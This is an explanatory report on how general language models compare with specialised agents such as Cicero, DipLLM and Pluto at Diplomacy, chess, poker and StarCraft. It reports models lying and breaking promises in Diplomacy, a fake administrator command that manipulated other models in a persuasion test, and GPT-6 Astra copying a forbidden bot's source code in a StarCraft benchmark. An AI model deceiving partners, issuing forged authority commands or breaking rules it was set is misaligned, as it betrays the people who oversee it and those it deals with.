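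Talk is still useful despite that result. In Meta's simulations against six agents trained to imitate people, a silent Cicero scored 13.7 per cent, while the version that could talk scored 32.0 per cent. Imitation agents exaggerate the effect because they have learned to treat a large number of friendly messages as a sign of real friendship. Even so, a player who never answers will struggle to find allies among people. All these results most plausibly mean that Cicero needed passable conversation to be accepted as a partner, but outperformed other players because of its choice of moves.

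General models are most likely to surpass Cicero in conversation, because they are far larger than its language model and the harness gives them a record of each relationship. But Cicero did not win its games through conversation. A general model that persuaded people twice as often as Cicero would only match what human players already achieve with each other. It would still have to find the moves that left Cicero with nearly eight centres as Austria, compared with one for people. The prompted models of 2025 often wrote orders that the game program rejected.

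### How people and language models negotiate

It is also unproven whether general models negotiate better than Cicero. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people directly, but it used small models and no full games. It sorted messages by eight tactics, and a message can use several.

A language model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, did the labelling. Three of the researchers had labelled 128 messages by hand to check it. Given definitions and examples, the model agreed with them moderately well, and better than paid crowd workers had. It then labelled the messages in 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy, and the researchers compared each player's tactics with the supply centres that player gained or lost in the same year:

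| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained | Coefficient after allowing for message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game move | Proposes or discusses a move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | Builds trust between the two players | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | Justifies a move or predicts one | 0.18 | −0.18 |
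| Apology | Expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | Greets or praises the other player | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | Supports the other player's confidence | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | Shares feelings or opinions | 0.13 | −0.05 |

All eight correlations are positive, mainly because successful players write more. Once the researchers allowed for message length, only building rapport and talking concretely about moves still had a clear positive link with gaining centres. Even these links are modest. A model that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

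The researchers also compared eventual winners and losers when they held the same number of centres. With five centres, winners used the tactics about 20 times a year and losers about 12.5 times. This rules out the simplest objection, that winners talk more only because they are already ahead, but other objections remain. For instance, a player with reliable allies has more to discuss, and would do well even if the discussion achieved little.

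To compare language models with people, Li and colleagues had three models write the next message in 1,000 negotiations from human games. Magistral had 24 billion parameters, and the other two had 8 billion each. The researchers calculated each model's average use of the eight tactics per sentence and measured how differently it negotiated by the distance between those eight averages and the human ones. Magistral came closest to people. A version of Llama trained to imitate a reasoning model was furthest from them, with its largest gaps in talk about moves and in sharing information. All three models handled personal thoughts and reassurance poorly.

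Word counts show a similar difference. On a measure of words about relationships, commitment and authority, people scored 0.32 and the models scored between 0.44 and 0.64. The models often wrote about strengthening the alliance and shared goals, but their messages had little of the teasing, bluntness and changes of mind found in human messages. Fine-tuning on 18,420 messages from successful human negotiations brought the models' tactics somewhat closer to people's, but did not bring their vocabulary closer on every measure.

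A model can sound more like a successful player without being one. In one example, a fine-tuned model promises to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, neither of which is possible in a single turn. Under the taxonomy this is talk about a move, the tactic most closely linked with success, but a human ally would see at once that the offer was worthless. Li and colleagues state that they did not test whether their models win games. The models are also much smaller than the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, so the study provides little evidence of how those would negotiate.

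### No human trial of a prompted model

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published trial of a prompted 2025 or 2026 model against human Diplomacy players. In Every's AI Diplomacy project, language models play all seven powers. Every later announced a "Battle of the Bots", described in *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, in which people write the instructions and the models play. Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a league that has reached its 475th round, also has a language model in every seat.

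Specialised agents have a much better record against people than general models do. Before Cicero, Meta's researchers tested no-press agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts (*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*).

Wins over other models cannot fill the gap, because such matches may favour the wrong qualities. In simulations by Bakhtin and colleagues, removing Cicero's intents raised its score against six imitation agents from 32.0 to 35.5 per cent, although experts had found that intents improved its messages. Removing the filters that catch nonsense raised the score to 35.8 per cent, and making Cicero send about four times as many messages raised it to 50.4 per cent. The number of messages mattered far more against these opponents than almost anything else about them. A developer who chose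 between versions by such matches would have picked a Cicero that sent people many more messages of worse quality.

When the opponents were six copies of Cicero, sending the same large number of messages raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error. The value of the messages depended almost entirely on who received them. A general model that persuades other language models might therefore do well or badly against people, and matches between machines would not show which. People can also do things that the machines in such tests usually don't, such as lie more to a player they suspect is a bot or remember its habits from an earlier game.

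If scores vary as much as they did in Meta's simulations, a trial would need about 100 games with each system to show a ten-point difference between a general model and Cicero, and about 400 to show a five-point difference. With six people and two hours per game, even the smaller trial would take about 1,200 hours of human play per system.

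## Evidence from Diplomacy matches between machines

In public Diplomacy matches, general models have almost always played against other general models. These matches can be used to rank the models and measure how often they keep their promises, but not to tell whether any of them plays better or worse than Cicero. That would take matches that include both general models and specialised agents, and few have been published.

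### Early games between prompted models

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) changed the rules so that players also earn points for keeping fewer units than their supply centres allow, which rewards peace. Prompted language models reached high total scores under these rules, but other players could exploit their trust by turning on them.

In June 2025 Every published a series of games under the ordinary rules. According to HK01's *AI玩桌遊大激鬥 15回合揭真面目*, a press report in Chinese, Alex Duffy rotated 18 models through 15 games, each lasting one to 36 hours. Only OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won any. In one game, Gemini was close to winning when o3 secretly formed a coalition to stop it. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus joined after o3 offered a four-way draw, but o3 later betrayed and eliminated Claude.

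The project's makers took such episodes as evidence of the models' character. In their launch notice, Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, they wrote that o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Every wrote in its headline that the most successful models "learned to lie, deceive, and betray".

Fifteen games are too few to support that lesson. With seven seats per game, there were 105 seats in total, so each of the 18 models played about six games on average, in different seats and against different opponents. HK01 also notes that Duffy's article did not give the result of each game. A model that lies and wins may have won because of its tactics, a good seat or weak neighbours, and six games aren't enough to tell which.

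### One model against six copies of another

Duffy and colleagues later used the same harness to build a benchmark with much less of this noise. Each tested model plays France in 20 games against six copies of the 24-billion-parameter Devstral-Small, and a game stops at the end of 1925 if nobody has won.

The score for one game has three parts:

Score = Y_alive + SC + (Y_max − Y_win, only if the model wins)

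Y_alive is the last year in which the model is still in the game, up to the limit Y_max. SC is the number of supply centres it holds at that point. A winner also gets one point for every year by which the win beats the limit. The published averages lie between 29 and 42, which makes sense only if years count from 1900, so that 1925 is 25. Some possible results for France are:

- It loses its last centre in 1910 and scores 10.
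- It survives to 1925 with eight centres and scores 25 + 8 = 33.
- It survives to 1925 with 17 centres and scores 42, the most it can get without winning.
- It wins in 1925 with 18 centres and scores 43, the least it can get for a win.
- It wins in 1915 with 18 centres and scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

These are the average scores, with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers:

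| Model | Diplomacy score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
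| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

Even o3's average is lower than the score of any won game, so o3 did not win all 20. The average does not show how many it did win. France would average about 41 if it survived every game with 16 centres and never won, or if it won eight games in 1918, for 50 points each, and finished the other twelve with ten centres.

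If the seven players split the 34 centres equally, each would have about 4.9 centres and a score of about 30, which is a rough baseline for the benchmark. By that measure, Gemma and Mistral-Small were roughly level with the copies of Devstral-Small they faced. The baseline for France is probably a little higher, because France was the best seat for the human players in the paid games against Cicero described earlier.

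Duffy and colleagues also give a p-value of 0.79 for the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2. This is roughly consistent with the margins in the table being 95 per cent intervals, in which case a gap near the top of the table must reach about four points to be distinguishable from chance. The first six models lie within 3.1 points of each other, so the benchmark does not show that o3 is better than any of the other five, though it does show that o3 is better than Qwen3-235B and every model below it. If the 3.1-point gap between o3 and Llama 3.3 70B is real, detecting it would take about 70 games with each model.

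Duffy and colleagues read the table as evidence that general ability carries over to Diplomacy. The correlation between the two columns is 0.65, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in Diplomacy scores. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve models but came sixth at Diplomacy, seven points ahead of Mistral-Small, which people rate more highly as a chatbot. The trend suggests that newer general models will do better at Diplomacy without being trained for it, but chatbot rankings would be a poor substitute for testing the models in actual games.

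The researchers also ran the benchmark without negotiation for the two leading models, and o3 outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk. They suggest that good relations with other players may hold o3 back. The copies of Devstral-Small rated their relations with o3 highly even when it had a large army, and o3 may have been reluctant to take centres from allies. This is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only about 2.5 points, and a difference of that size would often arise by chance with 20 games per model.

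Two games that Duffy and colleagues describe suggest that a high score against Devstral-Small may not predict how well a model plays against stronger opponents. In the first, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened Italy, which Devstral-Small controlled. Italy did everything France asked, and France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908. In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave it up although it could have defended itself. Russia then attacked Ankara too, and by the autumn of 1905 Turkey had no centres left. In its last messages, Turkey gave Russia information about Italy's plans. Two games prove little about Kimi-K2, but they show how a model could score well on this benchmark by intimidating weak opponents and still lose badly to stronger ones.

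### Broken promises

To measure reliability, Duffy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. One copy read France's messages and picked out promises, which it sorted into four types. If it found several possible promises at once, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy then compared each promise with France's next set of orders and decided whether France had kept it. They did this for four models, with eight games each, and found that the models broke between 35.2 per cent of their promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2 per cent (Kimi-K2). The rates depend heavily on what the model promised:

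| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to attack (defence) | 34.1% | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| To stay out of a conflict (neutrality) | 25.3% | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
| To join an attack (offence) | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| To support another unit | 74.4% | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join an attack, a kind of promise that all four models usually broke. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly promised to stay neutral, which is easier to honour. This difference explains only part of Kimi-K2's higher rate of broken promises. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 per cent of them, because it broke non-aggression promises more than twice as often as Gemini did.

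The judges are only moderately consistent. Three copies of GPT-4o with different randomness settings labelled the same 50 messages and agreed 84 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.5. Together, these figures imply that the copies would have agreed 68 per cent of the time by chance. Both figures measure only whether GPT-4o agrees with itself, so they can be high even if it misreads messages in the same way each time.

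A broken promise is also not always a lie. The second judge is instructed to count any failure to provide promised support as a broken promise, whatever the reason. Suppose England promises in good faith to support the French attack on Holland. Under this harness, the model playing England has to work out the order itself, and if it gets the order wrong, the judge may record a betrayal. For three of the four models, the recorded rate of broken promises is highest for support, which is also the order that weaker models handle worst. Duffy and colleagues think the models are weighing strategic cost and breaking the promises that would constrain them most, but mistakes in writing support orders could produce much the same pattern.

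Each model's private diary offers a better test because it records whether the model means to keep its word. This separates lies from promises the model meant to keep but broke by mistake. The same distinction matters for any comparison with Cicero. The earlier study of Cicero found broken commitments in less than 1 per cent of all its messages to people, but most of those messages contain no promise, so the figure can't be compared with rates of 35 to 51 per cent.

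Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion separately, and the result shows how far success with machines can depend on weaknesses that people don't share. They set up a position in 1920 in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of talks to improve matters. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. They told Turkey which method to use and repeated each one 20 times:

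- Reasoned argument and appeals to fairness or empathy rarely worked. In the version Duffy and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference, the success rates for these methods could not be distinguished from zero.
- Lies and sincere apologies worked clearly better. The researchers put the success rate for lies at 11 per cent.
- A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to obey, worked 31 per cent of the time and moved attitudes more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument.

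Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were the most persuasive. GPT-4.1 mini almost never persuaded its target until it could use the fake command. A human player would ignore such a message or laugh at it, and its value against other models depends entirely on how they handle instructions from other players. Mistral-Small was the only target, so other models may be much harder to fool.

### Rankings since 2025

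The models in that benchmark all date from 2025 or earlier, and few results have been published for newer ones. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists scores for 15 models, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 60 per cent, o3 and Grok 4 Fast at 58, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 57. AFM-4.5B is last at 31 per cent. CodeSOTA sells evaluations, and its listing omits who ran the games, how many were played and who the opponents were. The percentages are normalised scores, so they may not be win rates.

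Five models appear in both the listing and the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, in nearly the same order. In each, o3 is first, o4-mini fourth and Llama 4 Maverick last, and only Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash swap places. This agreement gives the listing some credibility, unless both rankings come from the same harness and so may share its quirks. Taken at face value, the listing shows little progress at the top between o3, from the spring of 2025, and the best models of that November.

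A chart posted online in late September 2026 shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far ahead of other models in skill and not lying much. The post is unverified and should carry little weight until its method, opponents and number of games are public. A large lead over other frontier models would be a real advance, but a frontier model of 2026 would be expected to beat six small models easily. "Not lying much" could mean few false statements, few broken promises or few promises made. If the chart holds up, it would be evidence against the conclusion that Every's games seemed to support, that the strongest models win by deceit. Cicero's results were already a reason to doubt that conclusion, since it beat most people while breaking its word less often than they did.

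### A fine-tuned model against the specialised agents

*DipLLM* reports the best-documented matches between a language model and Cicero, but covers only no-press Diplomacy. It fine-tunes a language model in two steps and measures separately what the prompt achieved and what the training added.

The first step changes only how the program asks for orders. A player with just three units has about 26³ = 17,576 combinations to choose from. The DipLLM program asks the language model about one unit at a time and puts the orders already chosen into the next prompt, so the model makes three choices among 26. In symbols, if *s* is the position and *a*₁ to *a*_D are the orders for the player's D units, the probability of the whole set is a product:

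π(a₁, …, a_D | s) = π₁(a₁ | s) · π₂(a₂ | s, a₁) · … · π_D(a_D | s, a₁, …, a_{D−1})

The model can still produce any combination of orders, and each order can take account of the earlier ones. For example, it can order a unit to support an attack it has just written.

The second step was to train the language model on positions from games played by DipNet, a 2019 agent that learned from human games. For each position, a search algorithm called piKL-Hedge, a relative of Cicero's planner, estimated the value of the possible orders. The developers then trained the model towards the kind of policy that Cicero's planner computes, with DipNet as the model of human play. They split the value of each set of orders into one value per unit and weighted each training example exponentially by its value, so an order whose value is higher by 1 counts about 2.7 times as much.

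They tested four versions, each playing one power against six copies of DipNet. Par under sum-of-squares scoring is again 14.3 per cent:

| How the program asks for orders | Fine-tuned? | Average score | Games won | Games in which it lost all its centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units at once | No | 0.2% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| All units at once | Yes | 0.8% | 0.0% | 80.8% |
| One unit at a time | No | 9.9% | 6.7% | 53.3% |
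| One unit at a time | Yes | 29.4% | 25.2% | 29.0% |

Changing how the program prompts the model raised the score from 0.2 to 9.9 per cent without any training, which shows that the harness matters, as the prompt revisions described earlier did. The model was still below par against DipNet, the weakest of the specialised agents in these tests. Fine-tuning then nearly tripled the score, though it was almost useless when the model had to produce all its orders at once. The third row is less certain because it may rest on as few as 15 games. Its percentages for wins, survivals and defeats match one, six and eight games out of 15.

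The developers built a second prompted player using methods from *Richelieu* (2024), a language-model agent for Diplomacy. It was prompted to reason about the other players' aims, reflect on past decisions and set itself intermediate goals. It played so badly that they left it out of the main comparison. They also left out a model that they had fine-tuned on the same data without the unit-by-unit method.

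In these tests, a prompt alone did not make an ordinary language model competent at the tactics, but a modest amount of training did. The results do not set a limit on what a frontier model could do from a prompt. The prompted players were language models chosen for an experiment in fine-tuning, and Duffy and colleagues found that larger models handle complicated positions and support orders much better than small ones.

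For the main comparison, the developers let five agents play each other in games where one agent held a single power and copies of another held the other six:

| Agent | Average score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Cicero, without its planner | 20.8% | 20.5% |
| DNVI (self-play, starting from human games) | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DORA (self-play from scratch) | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| DipNet (imitation of human games) | 1.8% | 1.1% |

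DipLLM's 2.2-point lead over Cicero is about seven standard errors, so luck does not explain it. However, the matches tested only part of Cicero. To save computing time, every agent in this table played its first answer without searching for better moves, and none could send messages. Cicero therefore played without its search, the part that most plausibly won its games against people, and its language model was not used.

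In a second experiment the developers switched Cicero's search back on and increased it in steps. DipLLM, still without search, played one power against six copies of Cicero. It won more than 14.3 per cent of games at every step, although it used only 10 to 20 per cent of Cicero's computing time per turn. A player equal in strength to the other six would win 14.3 per cent of games if every game had a winner. Some games end in draws, so DipLLM's advantage is if anything slightly larger than it looks. This is the strongest published evidence that a language model can beat Cicero's tactics, but DipLLM had been trained for the game. The experiment also did not test a lone Cicero against six copies of DipLLM.

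### How much less data DipLLM used

DipLLM's developers claim it surpassed Cicero with 1.5 per cent of Cicero's training data. Meta did not publish how many games Cicero generated in self-play, so the developers estimated the number from the GPUs it used, which they put at up to 448. This estimate could be far off, but even if the true share were several times higher, Cicero would still have needed far more data.

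The figure also leaves out what DipLLM took from earlier models. DipNet, which was trained on a large archive of human games, supplied the positions and the standard of human-like play. The search needed a network to estimate the value of positions, and that network came from earlier reinforcement learning on Diplomacy. Much of what the general model learned about the game therefore came from a specialised agent. The developers name this dependence on other models' data as a limitation and suggest self-play as the next step. Anyone doing the same for a new negotiation game would first need an equivalent of DipNet.

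One experiment measures more fairly how much data a language model saves. The developers trained both DipNet and the language model further on the same new games and tested each against six copies of the original DipNet. With very little data, DipNet, which was built for the game, did better. With 100 games the language model had overtaken it, and with 500 it was 6.7 percentage points ahead. Pretraining on general text seems to have helped the model learn good Diplomacy tactics quickly, although it did not teach the model those tactics by itself.

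*Richelieu* falls between the two approaches. Duffy and colleagues class it with the systems that still need some training for the game, because it improves by playing against copies of itself. Its developers also compared it with Cicero. Even a convincing result in that comparison would not show whether a 2026 frontier model can do as well from a prompt, because *Richelieu* used a 2024 language model and practised Diplomacy first.

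### What a match between Cicero and a frontier model would take

Nobody appears to have published a full-press match between Cicero and a frontier model of 2025 or 2026. The existing results can't be combined to predict how one would go, because the agents had no common opponent. The prompted models in the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues played Devstral-Small, while Cicero played people, imitation agents and DipLLM. An easy first step would be to play o3 or a newer model against six copies of DipNet without negotiation and compare its score with the 9.9 and 29.4 per cent in the table above. That would show whether frontier models have caught up in tactics with only a prompt.

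A full match needs more games than most Diplomacy experiments have used. Suppose a general model plays one power against six copies of Cicero. If it is no better than Cicero, it wins one game in seven. Suppose it is in fact good enough to win one in four, and that the test should have a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (two-sided) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With *p*₀ = 1/7 and *p*₁ = 1/4, the number of games is

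n = [(1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]² = [(0.686 + 0.364) / 0.107]² ≈ 96

The number 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. In 96 games, an equal player would win about 14 and a player with a win rate of one in four would win about 24. The researchers would conclude that the model is better if it won about 21 or more. With 20 games, the number in the benchmark by Duffy and colleagues, the model would have to win at least seven, and a player with a win rate of one in four would manage that only about one time in five. A smaller advantage takes many more games to detect, about 320 if the model's true win rate were one in five.

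The calculation assumes that each game produces one winner. Most human games end in draws, and if only 40 per cent of games had a winner, an equal player would win fewer than 6 per cent of all games. The organisers could avoid this by counting the player with the most centres as the winner, or by using sum-of-squares shares, as Meta did. They would also want to rotate the seats, so 98 games would be a sensible number, with 14 in each of the seven seats. Another 98 games with one Cicero against six copies of the general model would show whether the result depends on which agent holds most of the seats.

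Cost is a minor obstacle to such a match. Based on the earlier estimates of Cicero's running costs, both halves would need between about $2,000 and $70,000 of GPU time, depending on how fast the games had to be played, plus perhaps $8,000 for the general model at o3's prices.

The rules of negotiation would be harder to settle. Cicero sends short messages one after another, as players do in an online league, while the harness gives general models a few rounds in which everybody writes at once. Meta's simulations showed that the number of messages can matter as much as their content, so both sides would need the same message limit. Ideally, they would also play a version without negotiation, to measure how much negotiation affected the results.

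Each side could also win by exploiting a fault that has little to do with negotiation. Within a few games, a frontier model might find that thanking Cicero for an agreement that was never made can change its forecasts. Cicero has no comparable trick because it only writes messages in the style of human players, but a general model that relies on polite promises could lose to it where an experienced person would not. The organisers should therefore publish the messages along with the scores, so that others can check whether the winner negotiated well or exploited a fault in its opponent.

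## Evidence from poker, chess, StarCraft and social deduction games

Diplomacy combines calculation with talk, so a general model's results there don't show which of the two it does well. Other games separate the two. Chess and poker mostly reward exact calculation, StarCraft also requires fast control of many units, and players win Werewolf and similar games almost entirely by talking. The results also depend on the general model's role in the game.

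### Three ways for a general model to enter a game

A general model can choose each move itself, as the Diplomacy models in the harness described earlier do. It can also call an engine, a specialised program that calculates good moves, and pass on the answer. Or it can write a new specialised program that then plays without the model.

| What the general model does | What picks the moves | What the user pays for | What happens to specialised systems |
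|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each move | The general model | Computation on every turn | The model could replace them, if it plays well enough |
| Calls an engine | The engine | A little computation by both | The existing engine stays in use |
| Writes a program | The new program | The writing, then almost nothing per game | A new one appears |

A chat assistant that can run Stockfish, a free chess engine stronger than any human player, gives excellent chess advice even if its language model could not find the moves alone. Without Stockfish, the assistant would be only as good at chess as the model is. The same arrangement would work in Diplomacy. A general model could get its orders from Cicero's planner and write the messages itself, which would be close to Cicero's own design with a much larger language model.

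If a general model can write a good game-playing program, people may no longer need to build specialised agents by hand, but the program would still be a specialised agent.

### Chess and poker

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, run Game Arena, a platform where language models play each other. It began with chess and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led the rankings in all three games.

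These rankings show which language model is best, but not how good the best one is compared with an engine. Game rankings often use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference *d* between two players' ratings:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 100 points higher than its opponent should score about 64 per cent. Only the difference in ratings matters, so the expected score is the same for models rated 1,500 and 1,600 as for models rated 2,500 and 2,600. A ranking of models that have played only each other would therefore look the same whether the group was far weaker than an engine or close to it.

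Games against an opponent of known strength would settle this. If a model scored 10 points in 100 games against a chess engine set to play at a rating of 1,500, the Elo formula would put the model's rating 382 points lower, at about 1,120. If it lost all 100 games, the result would show only that the gap is large, so the test needs an engine with adjustable strength or several opponents of different strengths.

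In the *MicroRTS LLM Competition*, part of a 2026 computing conference, language models play a simplified real-time strategy game against the same six programs. These range from one that moves almost at random to Tiamat and CoacAI, two strong entries from earlier contests. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100, averaged over two map sizes. The score measures how well a model does against specialised programs, and it stays comparable when new models arrive.

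Game Arena's rankings can't show whether a general model has caught up with chess or poker engines, but the gap is probably wide when the model has to choose every move itself. In chess, one serious mistake is usually enough to lose against a strong engine. A model that avoids serious mistakes on 98 per cent of its moves will complete a 40-move game without one only 45 per cent of the time (0.98⁴⁰). At 99.5 per cent, it will still make at least one in nearly a fifth of its games. Even a model that made no serious mistakes would have to match an engine that examines millions of positions a second.

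Poker depends on calculating how often to bluff, call or fold. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 after the last card. The opponent has to pay $100 for a chance to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent can safely fold every hand that only beats a bluff if the player bluffs less often than that, and should call with all of those hands if the player bluffs more often. Specialised poker programs calculate such frequencies for a huge number of situations, and they beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017 and at six-player tables in 2019. A general model that chooses its own moves has to estimate the frequencies and then randomise its choices to match them.

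Luck also makes poker results slow to measure. In no-limit hold'em, the standard deviation of a single hand's result is typically ten big blinds or more (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet), while a good player's edge may be only a twentieth of a big blind per hand. Measuring the average that precisely takes about (1.96 × 10 / 0.05)², or roughly 150,000 hands. Organisers can reduce the number by dealing the same cards twice with the players swapped. Without this correction, the weaker player could easily win a short contest between a model and an engine.

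### StarCraft

StarCraft players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time as their opponents, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Specialised agents played it well years before language models attempted it. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019 and outperformed 99.8 per cent of players on the European servers, according to PC Gamer's *How a team of AI researchers took on all comers*. As with Cicero, its opponents did not know they were playing a machine, though DeepMind had to keep changing AlphaStar's usernames because people noticed.

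*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2024) tested ten language models on a text version of the game, with events condensed into summaries so that the models could decide faster. Most beat the game's built-in opponent at level 5, and fine-tuned models played about as well as people in the Gold league. Gold is the third lowest of seven leagues, so even the fine-tuned models were far below AlphaStar.

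More recent contests have the models write a program, and speed is a good reason to do so. *Pluto*, a specialised agent for the older game StarCraft: Brood War, makes a decision every six frames. At the usual competitive speed of about 24 frames a second, that is about four decisions a second, or 3,600 in a 15-minute game. Each decision takes about 15 milliseconds on a modern graphics card, so the whole game takes less than a minute of computing. A language model that took five seconds per decision would need five hours.

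*LLM Skirmish (2026)*, published in February, was an early contest of this kind. The models wrote their battle strategies as code, which they could revise between the five rounds of each tournament. Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 per cent of its matches, but all its opponents were other language models.

StarSkirmish, a benchmark by Kai McPheeters, also includes specialised opponents. Each model has one hour to write a Brood War bot in C++. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports that the models can compile their code, play practice matches and study the match records to find faults. The bots play Protoss, one of the game's three races, on one of three maps, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026). They face other models' bots and several tiers of established ones, from simple programs to some that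 people have improved for years.

The scale gives 100 points to Stardust, a Protoss bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020. Life.ru's *ИИ поймали на читерстве на турнире по StarCraft* reports that GPT-6 Astra had 51 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 50 in early October 2026. According to the project's website, quoted in Europa Press' *GPT-6 Astra no duda en hacer trampas* (2026), these two and GPT-6 Sol were clearly ahead of every other language model tested. GPT-6 Sol gave the best performance for its cost.

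Playtech reports that neither leading model matched Stardust, so Astra's score of 51 can't mean that its bot won half its games against it. The two sides also had very different amounts of time. The public code of bmnielsen's *Stardust* has 2,123 recorded changes, which would come to about a year of full-time work if each had taken only an hour. Reaching half of Stardust's score in one hour is impressive, but it is little evidence of what the models could do with more time.

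McPheeters also runs Hillclimb, a version with no one-hour limit. Astra and Opus 5.5 keep improving their bots as they climb through five tiers of opponents, with Stardust and PurpleWave, another strong bot, at the top. The models may practise against established bots but may not read their source code, as Bauer explains in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*. On 2 October McPheeters had to restore an earlier version of Astra's code because Astra had copied Stardust. A few hours later he said that Astra could beat top-tier bots, and Europa Press reported that only Pluto was left.

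If that is right, a general model can now write a Brood War program that beats some of the best ones people have written. The evidence comes mainly from the organiser's posts, and there is no published table of results. Astra may also have learned something from Stardust's code that restoring the old files did not remove.

Pluto was a much harder opponent. On 4 October McPheeters announced a match between Astra and "the best StarCraft bot in the world: Pluto" (La Nación, *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft*, 2026). Later that day he asked whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and two hours afterwards he said it could not (Slashdot, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, 2026). The posts suggest that Astra's bot lost all 1,000 games, but they don't give a full record of the match.

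If Astra's bot had a 0.3 per cent chance of winning each game, it would lose 1,000 in a row only about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Its true win rate was therefore probably below 0.3 per cent, which corresponds to an Elo gap of at least 1,000 points. This calculation assumes the games were independent, but they were not entirely. A bot with one bad weakness can lose the same way every time, and Pluto chooses its opening using its record of wins and losses against each opponent.

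Pluto's project page describes a single neural network that learned by self-play and has "no scripted play". Press reports call it a bot made by a human, which is true only in the sense that a person built the system. It is the same general kind of system as AlphaStar and runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Astra's program reportedly beat strong bots written by people, then lost every game to this self-trained specialised agent.

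Learned agents have not always led in Brood War. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a Starcraft shootout* reported that an old-fashioned bot won an earlier edition of a long-running university contest. Stardust and PurpleWave are a fair measure of what people can write by hand, but no longer of the best specialised agents.

Astra's defeat is evidence about only one model in one week. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A newer model might write a better bot, or use the available time to train its own network. The second would be more interesting, because the general model would be copying the method behind Pluto instead of competing with it using hand-written rules.

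### Games that turn on talk

In Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to the hostile side, and the others try to identify them through discussion and voting. Game Arena uses it to test how well models communicate and detect deception. Blood on the Clocktower is a similar but more complicated game. A good team faces an evil team led by a player called the Demon, and only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon before the evil team has killed them off. Most players have a special power, such as learning something about another player, but the information they get can be false.

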